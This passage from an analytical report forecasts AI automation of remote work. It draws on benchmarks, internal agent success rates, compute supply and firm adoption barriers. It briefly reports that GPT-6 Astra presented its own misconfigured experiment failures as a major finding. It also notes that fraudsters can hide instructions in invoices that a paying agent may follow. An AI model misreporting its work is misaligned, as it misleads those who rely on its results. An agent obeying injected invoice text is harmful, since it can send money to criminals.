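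In October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5 percent of projects, or about six of 240. Of the failures, 45.6 percent were below professional standard and 35.7 percent were incomplete or malformed.

That result is now more than a year old. An unconfirmed figure for July 2026 puts the best automation rate at 16.1 percent. If that is correct, the rate rose more than sixfold in nine months, but AI still failed on five projects out of six.

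AI's success rate on remote work as a whole could be higher or lower than its score on the index. Many of the projects are visual or audio work, and AI has had more practice at writing and programming. A commission for a 3D animation is also very different from an accounts clerk's weekly work. The researchers excluded back-end programming, which AI would probably have done well, because their evaluation website couldn't display it. But they also made the test easier by leaving out projects that required talking to a client or waiting for results, both of which are routine in ordinary jobs.

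### Employees' own tasks

Epoch AI has tested AI on its own staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried using AI for three tasks, and it failed at all of them. It rebuilt an interactive economic model as a working website, but many of the results were badly wrong. It wrote an article that still had so many small errors after about 40 comments that the researcher preferred to start again. When it copied another article to the publishing platform Substack, it transferred the main text correctly but invented the footnotes.

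Epoch has since turned this exercise into a regular test, the Epoch Automation Reports, with tasks such as graphic design and planning research. Agents have to find the relevant context and use the same kinds of tools as the staff. Epoch then grades the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to an agent.

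In October 2026, the leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both averaged 65 percent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this doesn't mean AI is 65 percent of the way to automating the work, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones. A human employee would have had to revise any of these results after submitting it.

The mistakes were often failures of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but put so much information in a chart that it was hard to read. Someone who checked only that the experiment had run and that the chart contained the right data might have missed both problems.

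A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that none met the employee standard.

The scores may understate progress, because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered and keeps those it still does badly. It dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Epoch is also a small organisation with unusual work, so its average score is weak evidence of how well AI can do payroll or customer service.

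OpenAI has data on many more real tasks because its researchers hand work to agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without any help, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

Agents' success depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

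In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with a 46 percent success rate on much shorter tasks, because an agent can complete some tasks that would take a person several days and still fail at many that would take an afternoon.

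### The dispute over METR's trend

OpenAI's figures have led to an argument about whether METR's time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's figures with time horizons for recent models. METR hasn't measured all of these models, so Naam used horizons estimated from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

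At an 80 percent success rate, the horizons inferred in this way were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in similar data from Google. For the best models available on 1 September, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that agents inside OpenAI reach 80 percent success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes or less, and agents inside Google only on tasks that take about nine minutes or less.

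Critics have replied that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the comparison, that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of those Naam examined, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. The last objection seems important. If a quarter of the tasks at every length lack a file or permission the agent needs, even the most capable agent can't reach 80 percent success at any length.

Using an 80 percent success threshold also makes the gap look especially large. A curve like METR's drawn through the two available points (80 percent success at 12 minutes and 46 percent at about three hours) crosses 50 percent at about two hours. The same agent can therefore be described as dependable on 12-minute research tasks or as able to complete half of all two-hour ones, which sounds much more capable.

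Naam's central point holds because even two hours is far short of what METR's trend would suggest for late 2026. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is short, but if the difference continues, forecasts based on METR's trend will be too early for ordinary work.

### Why the results differ

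| Measurement | Work tested | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Technical tasks with clear goals | Passing a program's check half the time | Horizon of about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026) |
| OpenAI | Research tasks of two to four hours that staff gave to agents | Finishing without help | 46% (October 2026) |
| Hong and colleagues | Epoch AI's own office tasks | Meeting every requirement for an employee's work | 65% of requirements met (October 2026) |
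| Mazeika and colleagues | 240 freelance projects | A reasonable client would accept the work | 2.5% (October 2025), 16.1% unconfirmed (July 2026) |

Much of the difference comes from how messy the work is. A clean task has a stated goal, comes with everything needed to do it, and produces a result that a program can check. Benchmarks tend to use such tasks because they are cheap to run and mark, and AI companies can use similar ones for training. METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks. Epoch AI has cautioned that the recent acceleration in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to check.

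AI agents' scores on the same task also depend on how the work is graded. METR found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests graded it. Software that passes every test may still be hard to maintain or may ignore the project's conventions. METR reported in a March 2026 note that many AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, would not have been accepted into the software they were meant to fix.

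Partial credit can hide how rarely a whole job is good enough. If an AI meets each of a report's ten requirements 65 percent of the time, its average score is 65 percent. But if the results for each requirement are independent, it meets all ten in only 1.3 percent of reports (0.65¹⁰). To meet all ten half the time, it would have to meet each one about 93 percent of the time. In practice, a report that meets one requirement tends to meet others too, so the share that meets all ten would be higher than 1.3 percent. Still, the example shows how a model can score 65 percent on a test that gives partial credit and almost nothing on a test that requires every part to be right, even if its work on the second is not much worse.

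The same effect makes progress uneven. As the score for each requirement rises from 65 to 93 percent, the share of acceptable reports in this example rises from about 1 percent to about 50 percent. Most of the practical benefit comes from the later gains in the score, as it did with Epoch's chart-making task.

Covering many occupations doesn't by itself make a benchmark realistic. Hundreds of experts helped OpenAI build GDPval from tasks in many professions. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it, yet Epoch AI saw little of the economic effect that result might suggest. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GDPval concentrates on work that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration. The projects in their own benchmark are much longer and require specialised files as well as text.

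Some newer tests instead use tasks chosen for their economic value. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx from 206 tasks in fields including finance, law, biology and chip design, with help from 14 specialised data companies. It left out industries such as government and real estate, where it expects less benefit from the most advanced AI. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A high average score can therefore hide a serious weakness, even in a field where AI is usually strong.

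The business professor Ethan Mollick calls this unevenness "jagged". He had early access to Claude Fable 5.2 and tested it against a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence, which requires AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) concluded that the model almost qualified. The remaining gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, so they are harder to describe and probably harder for an employer to anticipate.

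### Reliability over many steps

A 50 percent success rate is useful for comparing models but too low for most jobs. An agent that pays half of a company's invoices correctly would create more work than it saved, unless someone could easily tell which payments were correct.

High reliability is difficult because small risks accumulate. Suppose that a job has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the job is:

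0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The agent would fail nearly two-thirds of the time. To succeed on 90 percent of such jobs, it would need to make a tenth as many mistakes, getting each step right about 99.9 percent of the time.

Mistakes matter less in real work because people and software can catch them before they do damage. Suppose the agent checks each step, notices 90 percent of its errors and repeats those steps. About one step in 1,000 is then left with an uncorrected error, and the chance of completing all 100 steps rises from 37 to about 90 percent, even though the agent is no better at the steps themselves.

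Another option is to repeat the whole job. If each attempt independently has a 37 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 percent with three attempts and 90 percent with five. However, this only helps if there is a way to tell which attempt is correct. Many programs can be checked by running tests, and a reconciliation can be checked against the bank balance, but a person might have to read all five versions of an article or a business plan.

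Repeating the job also works only if the attempts fail for different reasons. The results for GPT-5 suggest that they often don't, since it failed every time on about a third of tasks near its horizon. Suppose it always succeeds on another third and half the time on the rest. One attempt then gives an average success rate of 50 percent. Three attempts with a perfect checker raise this to 62.5 percent, and no number of attempts can raise it above about 67 percent.

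OpenAI's internal data fit this picture better than they fit the simple calculation. If agents failed only because of a constant risk of mistakes, their 80 percent horizon would be about a third as long as their 50 percent horizon. The estimates are 12 minutes and two hours, which makes the 80 percent horizon only a tenth as long. So some short tasks must be very hard or impossible for the agents, even though they can do many long ones. More checking will help with careless errors, but an agent that can't tell a good chart from a bad one will also approve its own bad charts.

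Many employers will add a human reviewer. The agent will then do most of the work but won't be able to do the whole job, as with the payroll clerks' tasks, which agents could mostly do but seldom finish without a person. A forecast that requires AI to work unaided won't come true until reviewers find so few mistakes that firms stop checking most results.

### What the tests imply for 2028

OpenAI's figures give a rough estimate of when agents could complete nearly all well-defined research tasks. From March to October 2026, their success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent. The ratio of successes to failures nearly tripled, from 0.30 to 0.85. If it kept growing at that rate, agents would complete 90 percent of these tasks by about February 2028 and 99 percent by mid-2029. In inference coding, where they now succeed a quarter of the time, they would reach 90 percent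 in the second half of 2028.

This calculation rests on two measurements from one company, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents between the two. The true rate of progress was faster if they began to hand over harder tasks as the agents improved, and slower if they learned which tasks to avoid. The success rate will also never reach 90 percent if more than a tenth of the tasks are impossible. Still, the calculation shows that a 2028 date for this type of work doesn't require further acceleration.

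The estimate for visual computer use is less certain but gives a similar period. Its horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter than programming's, which puts it 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. Epoch AI found that horizons for computer use were doubling about twice a year, roughly as fast as in METR's main measure. Programming had a five-hour horizon in early 2026, and at that rate computer use would reach the same horizon between late 2028 and mid-2029. If the doubling time were four months, it would do so between late 2027 and spring 2028. Even then, the agent would succeed at only half of five-hour tasks, so the date would be later for forecasts that require an employee's reliability.

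No comparable estimate is possible for judgement, because Epoch's rubric and METR's open-ended tasks are too new to have a trend, and Epoch keeps removing the tasks that AI has learned to do. Wiblin asks whether AI is improving as fast at messy work as at clean tasks, and that question therefore remains open. If AI is improving as fast at both, it could plausibly do most computer-facing tasks to a good standard in 2028.

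The tests therefore support 2028 more strongly as a date for AI doing most tasks than for AI doing 90 percent of whole jobs. To do 90 percent of whole jobs by then, AI would have to improve quickly at the work researchers have measured least. That is possible, particularly if AI speeds up its own development as much as some forecasters expect, but the early 2030s fit the evidence at least as well.

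## Is there enough computing power to run AI at the scale of the workforce?

The AI chips running at the end of 2026 could do the daily work of anywhere from a few million to more than a billion people with computer-based jobs. The number depends mainly on how much an AI has to read and write to do one person's work. Even if AI could do the work in 2028, a shortage of chips would hold back wide deployment until the early 2030s on pessimistic assumptions, though it would cause no delay on optimistic ones.

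### Why a shortage is possible

An AI company trains a model once and can copy it at almost no cost, but each copy needs chips for as long as it works. If the wholesaler hands its bookkeeping to an agent, chips in a data centre have to process every invoice. The argument for a shortage has four steps:

1. Replacing more workers takes more inference compute, the computing power that runs trained models.
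2. Agents need much more of it than chatbots do. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. An agent writes many tokens to plan, use tools and check its work, and it keeps rereading long files.
3. The supply of chips, memory and electricity grows at a limited rate.
4. If AI became able to do most computer-facing work within a year or two, demand for compute could outgrow supply. The price would rise, and some employers would find it cheaper to keep their staff.

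The supply chain is narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips in AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* notes that customers still wanted more. The number of machines that print the most advanced chips grows by only about 20 percent a year, as Wiblin points out. AI chips also need fast memory, and specialised factories have to package the two together. Memory became scarce even for ordinary computers. The price of one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, according to Alderson, in *Is the AI compute crunch here?*

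AI computing power has roughly tripled each year because new chips are faster and a growing share of chip factories' output goes to AI.

### How many AI workers the chips could support

A simple formula gives the number of workers whose jobs AI could do at any one time:

AI workers supported = chips × share used for this work × tokens per second × seconds per day × utilisation ÷ tokens per worker per day

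**Chips.** Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips in H100-equivalents, named after the H100, an Nvidia chip common in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and 12 to 16 million of those were running. If growth has continued at nearly the 2025 rate, about 40 million are running now.

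The five AI developers with the most compute probably use a little under half of the world's total. OpenAI used about 44 percent of its compute to run models in 2025, and the rest for training and experiments. Multiplying these shares gives an estimate of about 20 percent of the world's compute for this work.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled how fast Nvidia's newest chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, and adjusted the results to match 111 real tests. Long inputs slow the model down considerably because, for each token it writes, the chip must fetch from memory a stored record of everything the model has read so far. With 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, which is typical of coding agents, all these chips together could write 6 billion tokens a second. They made up about 40 percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025, or 8 million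 H100-equivalents, so each H100-equivalent could write 750 tokens a second.

**Utilisation** here means the share of the day when the chips are busy, since Epoch AI's speeds already account for inefficient hardware. Half is a reasonable guess, because most office work happens in the daytime.

**Tokens per worker.** Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, suggests two ways to estimate how many tokens an AI would need to do a day of one person's work. The first uses the speed of human thought, which is about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for real tasks. It typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a programming task that takes a person an hour, so a full day's work could take up to 8 million.

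With these inputs, the chips could write about 260 trillion tokens a day for this work:

40 million × 0.2 × 750 × 86,400 × 0.5 ≈ 260 trillion

That is enough for 1.1 billion workers at 240,000 tokens a day, but only 32 million at 8 million tokens a day. About 61 million US jobs can be done entirely from home, so the high assumption covers roughly half of them and the low one covers them 18 times over. The result changes just as much with the length of the input:

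| Input for every 1,000 tokens of output | Workers at 240,000 tokens a day | Workers at 8 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 3.6 billion | 108 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 1.1 billion | 32 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 90 million | 2.7 million |

The number of workers AI chips can support depends mostly on how AI does the work, and much less on how many chips exist. The number of tokens a worker needs changes the estimate 33-fold, and the length of the input changes it 40-fold. The other assumptions matter less. Even if every AI chip in the world were used day and night only to replace workers, the estimate would rise only tenfold.

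OpenAI's operations provide a rough check on the calculation above, which assumes an average of 375 tokens a second from each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI estimated that in autumn 2025 the company produced 19 trillion tokens a day on about 480,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 460 tokens a second from each. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone was 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. A newer Epoch AI estimate, reported by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, is that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, but this is an upper bound and assumes that they run on cheap models.

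Observed use lies between the low and high assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each used about 1 million output tokens a day. Some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. These people still do their own jobs, so an agent that did the whole job might need more tokens.

A stronger model would also cost more to run than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit, which implies that GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run. If a model cost that much to run, there would be enough computing power for only about 9 million workers under the high assumption, or roughly one for each H100-equivalent set aside for the purpose.

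Even that pessimistic figure is only a few years of growth away from the size of the workforce, because capacity grows so quickly. Epoch AI expects that, for a model of fixed size, the number of tokens the world's chips can produce will grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, 9 million workers would become 61 million by mid-2028 and ten times that by mid-2030. If growth slowed to a doubling each year from the end of 2028, the tenfold increase would come in 2031 instead.

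The electricity supply would have to grow too. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. With the same equipment, running 61 million AI workers on the pessimistic assumptions would take roughly 65 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* found that the first 15 million H100-equivalents would draw more than 10 gigawatts, and data centres use about twice as much power as the chips inside them. But builders are adding power quickly. The record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

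### Evidence that compute is scarce

Over the past decade, the cost of a given amount of computing power fell by about 30 percent a year, but in 2026 it rose. Wiblin found that by July, renting an H100 cost 50 percent more than in December 2025, even though the chip dates from 2022 and much better ones were available. Demand had jumped because AI agents had become useful.

AI companies responded by rationing. Anthropic lowered its usage limits at busy times and rewarded customers for using its models at other times. It also agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, up to $15 billion a year for computing power, including the whole of the Colossus 1 data centre.

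Demand may continue to outgrow supply. The number of tokens processed has grown about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers, while capacity has grown 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI also estimated that software engineers would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second if all those who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. At the longest input length, the chips in Epoch AI's model could produce only 500 million tokens a second, so programmers alone could use up the supply for long and complicated tasks.

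Token counts are an imperfect measure of demand. They don't show how many tokens came from small, cheap models, so a tenfold rise in tokens doesn't necessarily mean a tenfold rise in demand for computing power.

Forecasters disagree about when computing power will be scarcest. Scott Alexander expects a shortage around 2028 and Wiblin expects one by 2030, while Alderson expects shortages to worsen through 2027 and then ease in 2028 as new factories open. Based on Epoch AI's figures, a later shortage is likely for the leading developers even if more factories open. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will use about 80 percent of it within five years. After that, their compute can't keep growing faster than the world's.

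### Evidence that compute will be cheap enough

A 50 percent rise in chip rental prices matters little if AI costs a small fraction of a wage. Redwood Research estimated that AI cost about 3 percent of a human wage on METR's tasks. Even if AI companies passed on the whole rise in chip prices, that would increase to only 4.5 percent. The price of AI would have to rise more than 30-fold before employers saved money by using people for these tasks.

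The 3 percent figure also stayed roughly constant as models took on longer tasks. Wiblin had feared that AI was improving mainly by using more compute on each question, which would eventually have made it more expensive than people. Models now write hundreds or thousands of times as much before answering as they did several years ago, but mostly because they are doing work that would also take a person much longer.

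One analysis of programming tasks can't establish what AI will cost in other jobs. Messy work may need more attempts and longer inputs, and the 3 percent figure excludes the wages of anyone who checks the results. Still, a 30-fold margin leaves room for much higher costs.

The cost of a given AI ability is also falling fast. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, faster than the cost of any earlier transformative technology. Suppose an AI can do an accountant's job on the capability date but costs ten times the accountant's salary. If its cost fell 13-fold a year, it would cost less than the accountant within 11 months. Costs may fall more slowly for whole jobs than for benchmarks, since small models often match large ones on tests before they match them in practice. If costs fell only threefold a year, reaching that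 point would take about two years.

Milkweed's *Compute as People* makes a more optimistic forecast based on falling prices. If the cost of running AI falls tenfold a year, it estimates, there would be enough computing power for about 1 percent of knowledge workers in 2025, 10 percent in 2026 and all of them in 2027. This forecast holds only if firms can keep using a model of the same ability as its price falls. Today's cheap models can do what the best ones did a year or two ago, but a firm that wants to replace an accountant in 2028 may need the newest and most expensive model.

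The world's capacity to run AI agents has recently grown faster than chip sales alone would suggest. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have faster memory and better connections, which help most with the long inputs that agents need. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, doubled its shipments in one quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

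There are also signs that growth in computing power is slowing. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the amount chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at that rate, total computing power will eventually grow about 2.5-fold a year too.

### Erdil's comparison with the human brain

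In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argued that the first AI workers would be expensive to run. Computers have the greatest advantage at tasks that evolution never prepared people for. Erdil estimated that they are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the online research that early agents did. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy is often hard for computers. As AI takes on the remaining tasks, its advantage in cost and speed should keep shrinking. AI also needs more examples than people do to learn something new. Erdil therefore expected that AI able to automate all remote work would at first use at least as much computing power when running as the brains of the people it replaces.

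Erdil estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of one H100. A chip can run for three eight-hour shifts a day, so with the share and utilisation assumed above, today's chips would support about 12 million workers, close to the 9 million from the pessimistic calculation. Matching a brain at Erdil's estimate would take no more compute than a large model would use to write 8 million tokens a day.

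It also wouldn't delay automation by decades if compute keeps growing at its present rate. Erdil considers the natural date for AI to overtake human work in economic importance to be when AI systems together have more inference compute than all human brains, or about 10²⁵ operations a second. Today's 40 million H100-equivalents provide about 1/250 of that. Even if AI companies used all their chips for inference, closing the gap would take five years if compute triples annually and eight if it doubles. But this threshold includes the brains of everyone in the world, including children and farmers, so AI would need much less compute to match only the people who work at computers.

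The brain estimate is very uncertain. *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a figure nearly 300 times higher than Erdil's. Comparing computing power with brains also gives a very different answer from counting tokens. For OpenAI in 2025, Epoch AI estimated about 100,000 workers by the first method and 7 million by the second. Counting tokens seems more reliable for tasks AI can already do, because it measures what AI uses, but there is no usage to measure for tasks AI can't yet do.

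Redwood's finding is evidence against Erdil's claim that AI's cost advantage is shrinking. If it were shrinking, the 3 percent figure should have risen as models took on harder tasks. But Redwood looked only at METR's technical tasks, and Erdil's argument is mainly about work that is less like programming.

Erdil considered two other objections, that AI companies can train a model once and use it everywhere, and that they can replace the most productive workers first instead of average ones. Erdil replied that AI already had these advantages in 2025, yet the industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, roughly the world's economic output per person. That figure had not grown since ChatGPT appeared, and Erdil thought it might fall by 2030.

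This reply is weaker than it looks, because revenue per chip measures what AI companies charge, not what the work is worth. Competition can keep the price of a useful service close to its cost. Revenue per chip also seems to have risen. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that number quadruples in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, and their annualised revenue reaches $200 billion, they will earn about $18,000 a year per H100-equivalent. The increase is modest, and the comparison is rough because Erdil's figure covered the whole industry, but Erdil thought revenue per chip could fall.

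### How a shortage would work through prices

A shortage of compute would hold back automation in some jobs before others, because prices would rise and the customers who gained the least from each token would stop buying first. Epoch AI expects the largest models to go to the most productive uses, such as programming, while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones.

An employer compares the wage with the total cost of the tokens, so AI would replace the best-paid workers first if every job took the same number of tokens. A lower-paid job can be worth automating sooner if it takes far fewer. Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and an agent needs 100,000 tokens to do an hour of the clerk's work. The employer would then pay up to $300 per million tokens. If an expert costs $150 an hour but an hour of that work takes 100 million tokens, the employer would pay at most $1.50 per million. GPT-5.5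 costs about $30 per million output tokens, which is already too expensive to make the expert's job worth automating, while the clerk's job would still be only just worth automating if the price rose tenfold.

These token counts come from a toy model of the labour market in *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*. The model divides computer-based and other cognitive work into five levels of difficulty, from 100,000 tokens for an hour of routine work to 10 billion for an hour of frontier research. It assigns each task to AI or people, whichever is cheaper. By the post's own account, the token counts are mostly guesses.

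Compute was not the main limit in any of the three scenarios that the post describes:

- In one, employment in cognitive work is 28 percent lower in 2030 than it would otherwise have been, and chips play no part in the limit.
- With slower progress, AI does about a seventh of all working hours in 2030. What holds it back is that it can't do the harder tasks, and there are too few people to do them.
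- With rapid progress, people have almost no cognitive work left by 2034. AI workers then use a noticeable part of the available compute, but still much less than all of it.

The post concludes that compute will be the limit only if many extremely valuable tasks take enormous amounts of it. This depends heavily on token counts. By the formula above, today's chips would support only about 320,000 AI experts if each used 100 million tokens an hour. The toy model shows no shortage partly because it assumes that the number of chips keeps growing and that the same work takes less compute each year. The conclusion that there will be no shortage is convincing for routine office work, which employs most of the people at risk, but not for the hardest professional jobs.

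AI companies might also find more valuable uses for compute than replacing clerks. If running many fast copies of a model speeds up AI research, a company could choose to use its scarce chips for that. Automating ordinary jobs would then have to wait, even though it would be profitable by itself.

### Paying for the data centres

These growth rates assume that investors continue to pay for construction. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1 percent of world output. The large cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70 percent a year, and that investment now takes up most of their operating profits. They will find it hard to keep up that pace without borrowing or earning much more from AI. Wiblin used a lower estimate of $600 billion for 2026 and reckoned that data centres would need to bring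 in about that much revenue every year to give investors a good return, because the chips don't last long.

AI developers also need money to rent the chips. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its revenue helps pay for this. Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38 percent to more than 70 percent in the year to May 2026, so it could absorb some of a rise in chip prices without raising its own prices.

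Investors became more doubtful in autumn 2026. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip companies' shares had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported in November that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

Lower share prices would reduce orders for 2027 and 2028, but they don't affect chips that are already running, and builders will probably finish most of the data centres they have started. Companies that pay for construction out of profits can keep building for longer than those that depend on borrowing or selling shares.

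Suppose a lasting fall in investors' confidence keeps spending on chips at its 2026 level, while chips keep becoming 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Manufacturers would then have sold about 150 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, compared with about 340 million if additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year. They would reach 340 million in early 2031, just over two years late. The freeze in spending would therefore delay AI workers by about two years if compute was the limit, and not at all if AI needed few tokens for the work. It could even speed up automation at some firms. If investors had lost confidence because demand for AI was disappointing, chips would be cheaper to rent, so replacing clerks with AI would cost less.

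## Why do firms take years to reorganise work around a new technology?

Installing a new technology is usually a small part of making it useful. A firm also has to connect the technology to its records, find out what its staff know but never wrote down, decide who checks the results, and change the steps before and after it. American factories did not get half their power from electric motors until about 40 years after the first power stations opened. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, needed almost 60 years to replace its operators with automatic exchanges. In programming, where AI arrived first, it has greatly increased the amount of code but has had much less effect on the amount of finished software.

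### What an employer has to sort out first

Even if an agent can do everything the wholesaler's accounts clerk does, it still needs access to the ledger, the bank account, suppliers' emails and the warehouse's delivery records. Some of these records may be in old programs that only a person at a screen can use, and the same supplier may appear under three different names. Someone has to build the connections and clean up the records before the agent can process its first invoice.

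The clerk also knows things that aren't recorded in any system, such as which supplier always bills twice in December and corrects it in January. The wholesaler can ask the clerk to write everything down, but people rarely remember an exception until it comes up. The wholesaler will learn about many of these exceptions only when the agent gets something wrong.

Evidence from programming is consistent with this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose oldest code dates from 2012. When developers started using AI, their output rose by 44 percent in collections of code created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller rise could have been chance. Old code tends to depend on decisions that nobody recorded, which may explain the difference. But the newer code also used more modern technology, which may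 have made it easier for AI to work with.

Checking the agent's work takes time too. If the clerk needs five minutes to enter an invoice and a person needs three minutes to check the agent's version, the wholesaler saves only 40 percent of the time. It could save more by checking a sample, but only once it knows that errors are rare. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one invoice in 1,000 is wrong, it would have to check about 3,000 in a row without finding a mistake. At 50 invoices a day, that takes 60 working days, and a cautious firm would repeat these checks whenever it switched models.

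A wholesaler that lets an AI agent pay its suppliers risks paying a fraudster, because criminals can hide instructions in an invoice and the agent may follow them. The wholesaler can limit the size of payments or require a manager's approval, but each safeguard leaves more work for people.

Contracts add delays beyond those from any legal restrictions. If the wholesaler has a three-year contract with a payroll provider, automating payroll may save nothing until the contract ends. Agreements with customers may restrict who can see their data. The wholesaler and its AI supplier also have to agree on who pays when the agent makes an expensive mistake.

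### Staff who resist

The person who knows most about a job is often the one an AI agent would replace, so that person has little reason to help automate it. Several surveys in 2026 suggest that such resistance is common. In April, the AI company Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 2,400 knowledge workers. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 29 percent admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy, as did 44 percent of Generation Z workers. Of those who admitted it, 30 percent said they didn't want AI to take their job, and 26 percent said AI had made them feel less valuable or creative.

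A WalkMe survey across 14 countries found that more than 54 percent of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand. In June, Software Finder surveyed 1,005 American workers. Half said they were actively resisting new AI tools, and 45 percent cited a fear of becoming replaceable, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*.

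These figures probably make deliberate resistance look more important than it is. Writer and Workplace Intelligence both have a commercial interest in AI adoption, and WalkMe sells software that helps employees use other software. Someone who avoided an AI tool once in a month may have done so because it was slow or inaccurate. None of the surveys measured how long resistance delayed a project.

Resistance can also make adoption look further advanced than it is. Researchers at Harvard Business School call it "symbolic adoption" when employees appear to comply while quietly undermining the technology. Pressure to use AI can distort usage figures even when employees aren't hostile to it. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon staff were giving the company's agent unnecessary tasks to raise their usage scores.

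### Why saving time on one step may not be enough

Even with a reliable agent and willing staff, the wholesaler may gain little if it automates one step and leaves the others alone. When steps follow one another, a simple formula gives the overall speed-up:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

Here *p* is the share of the total time that the automated step used to take, and *s* is how many times faster that step has become. Suppose that entering and matching invoices takes 40 percent of the time between receiving a bill and paying it. If AI does this ten times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.6 times faster. Even if AI did it instantly, the process would be less than 1.7 times faster.

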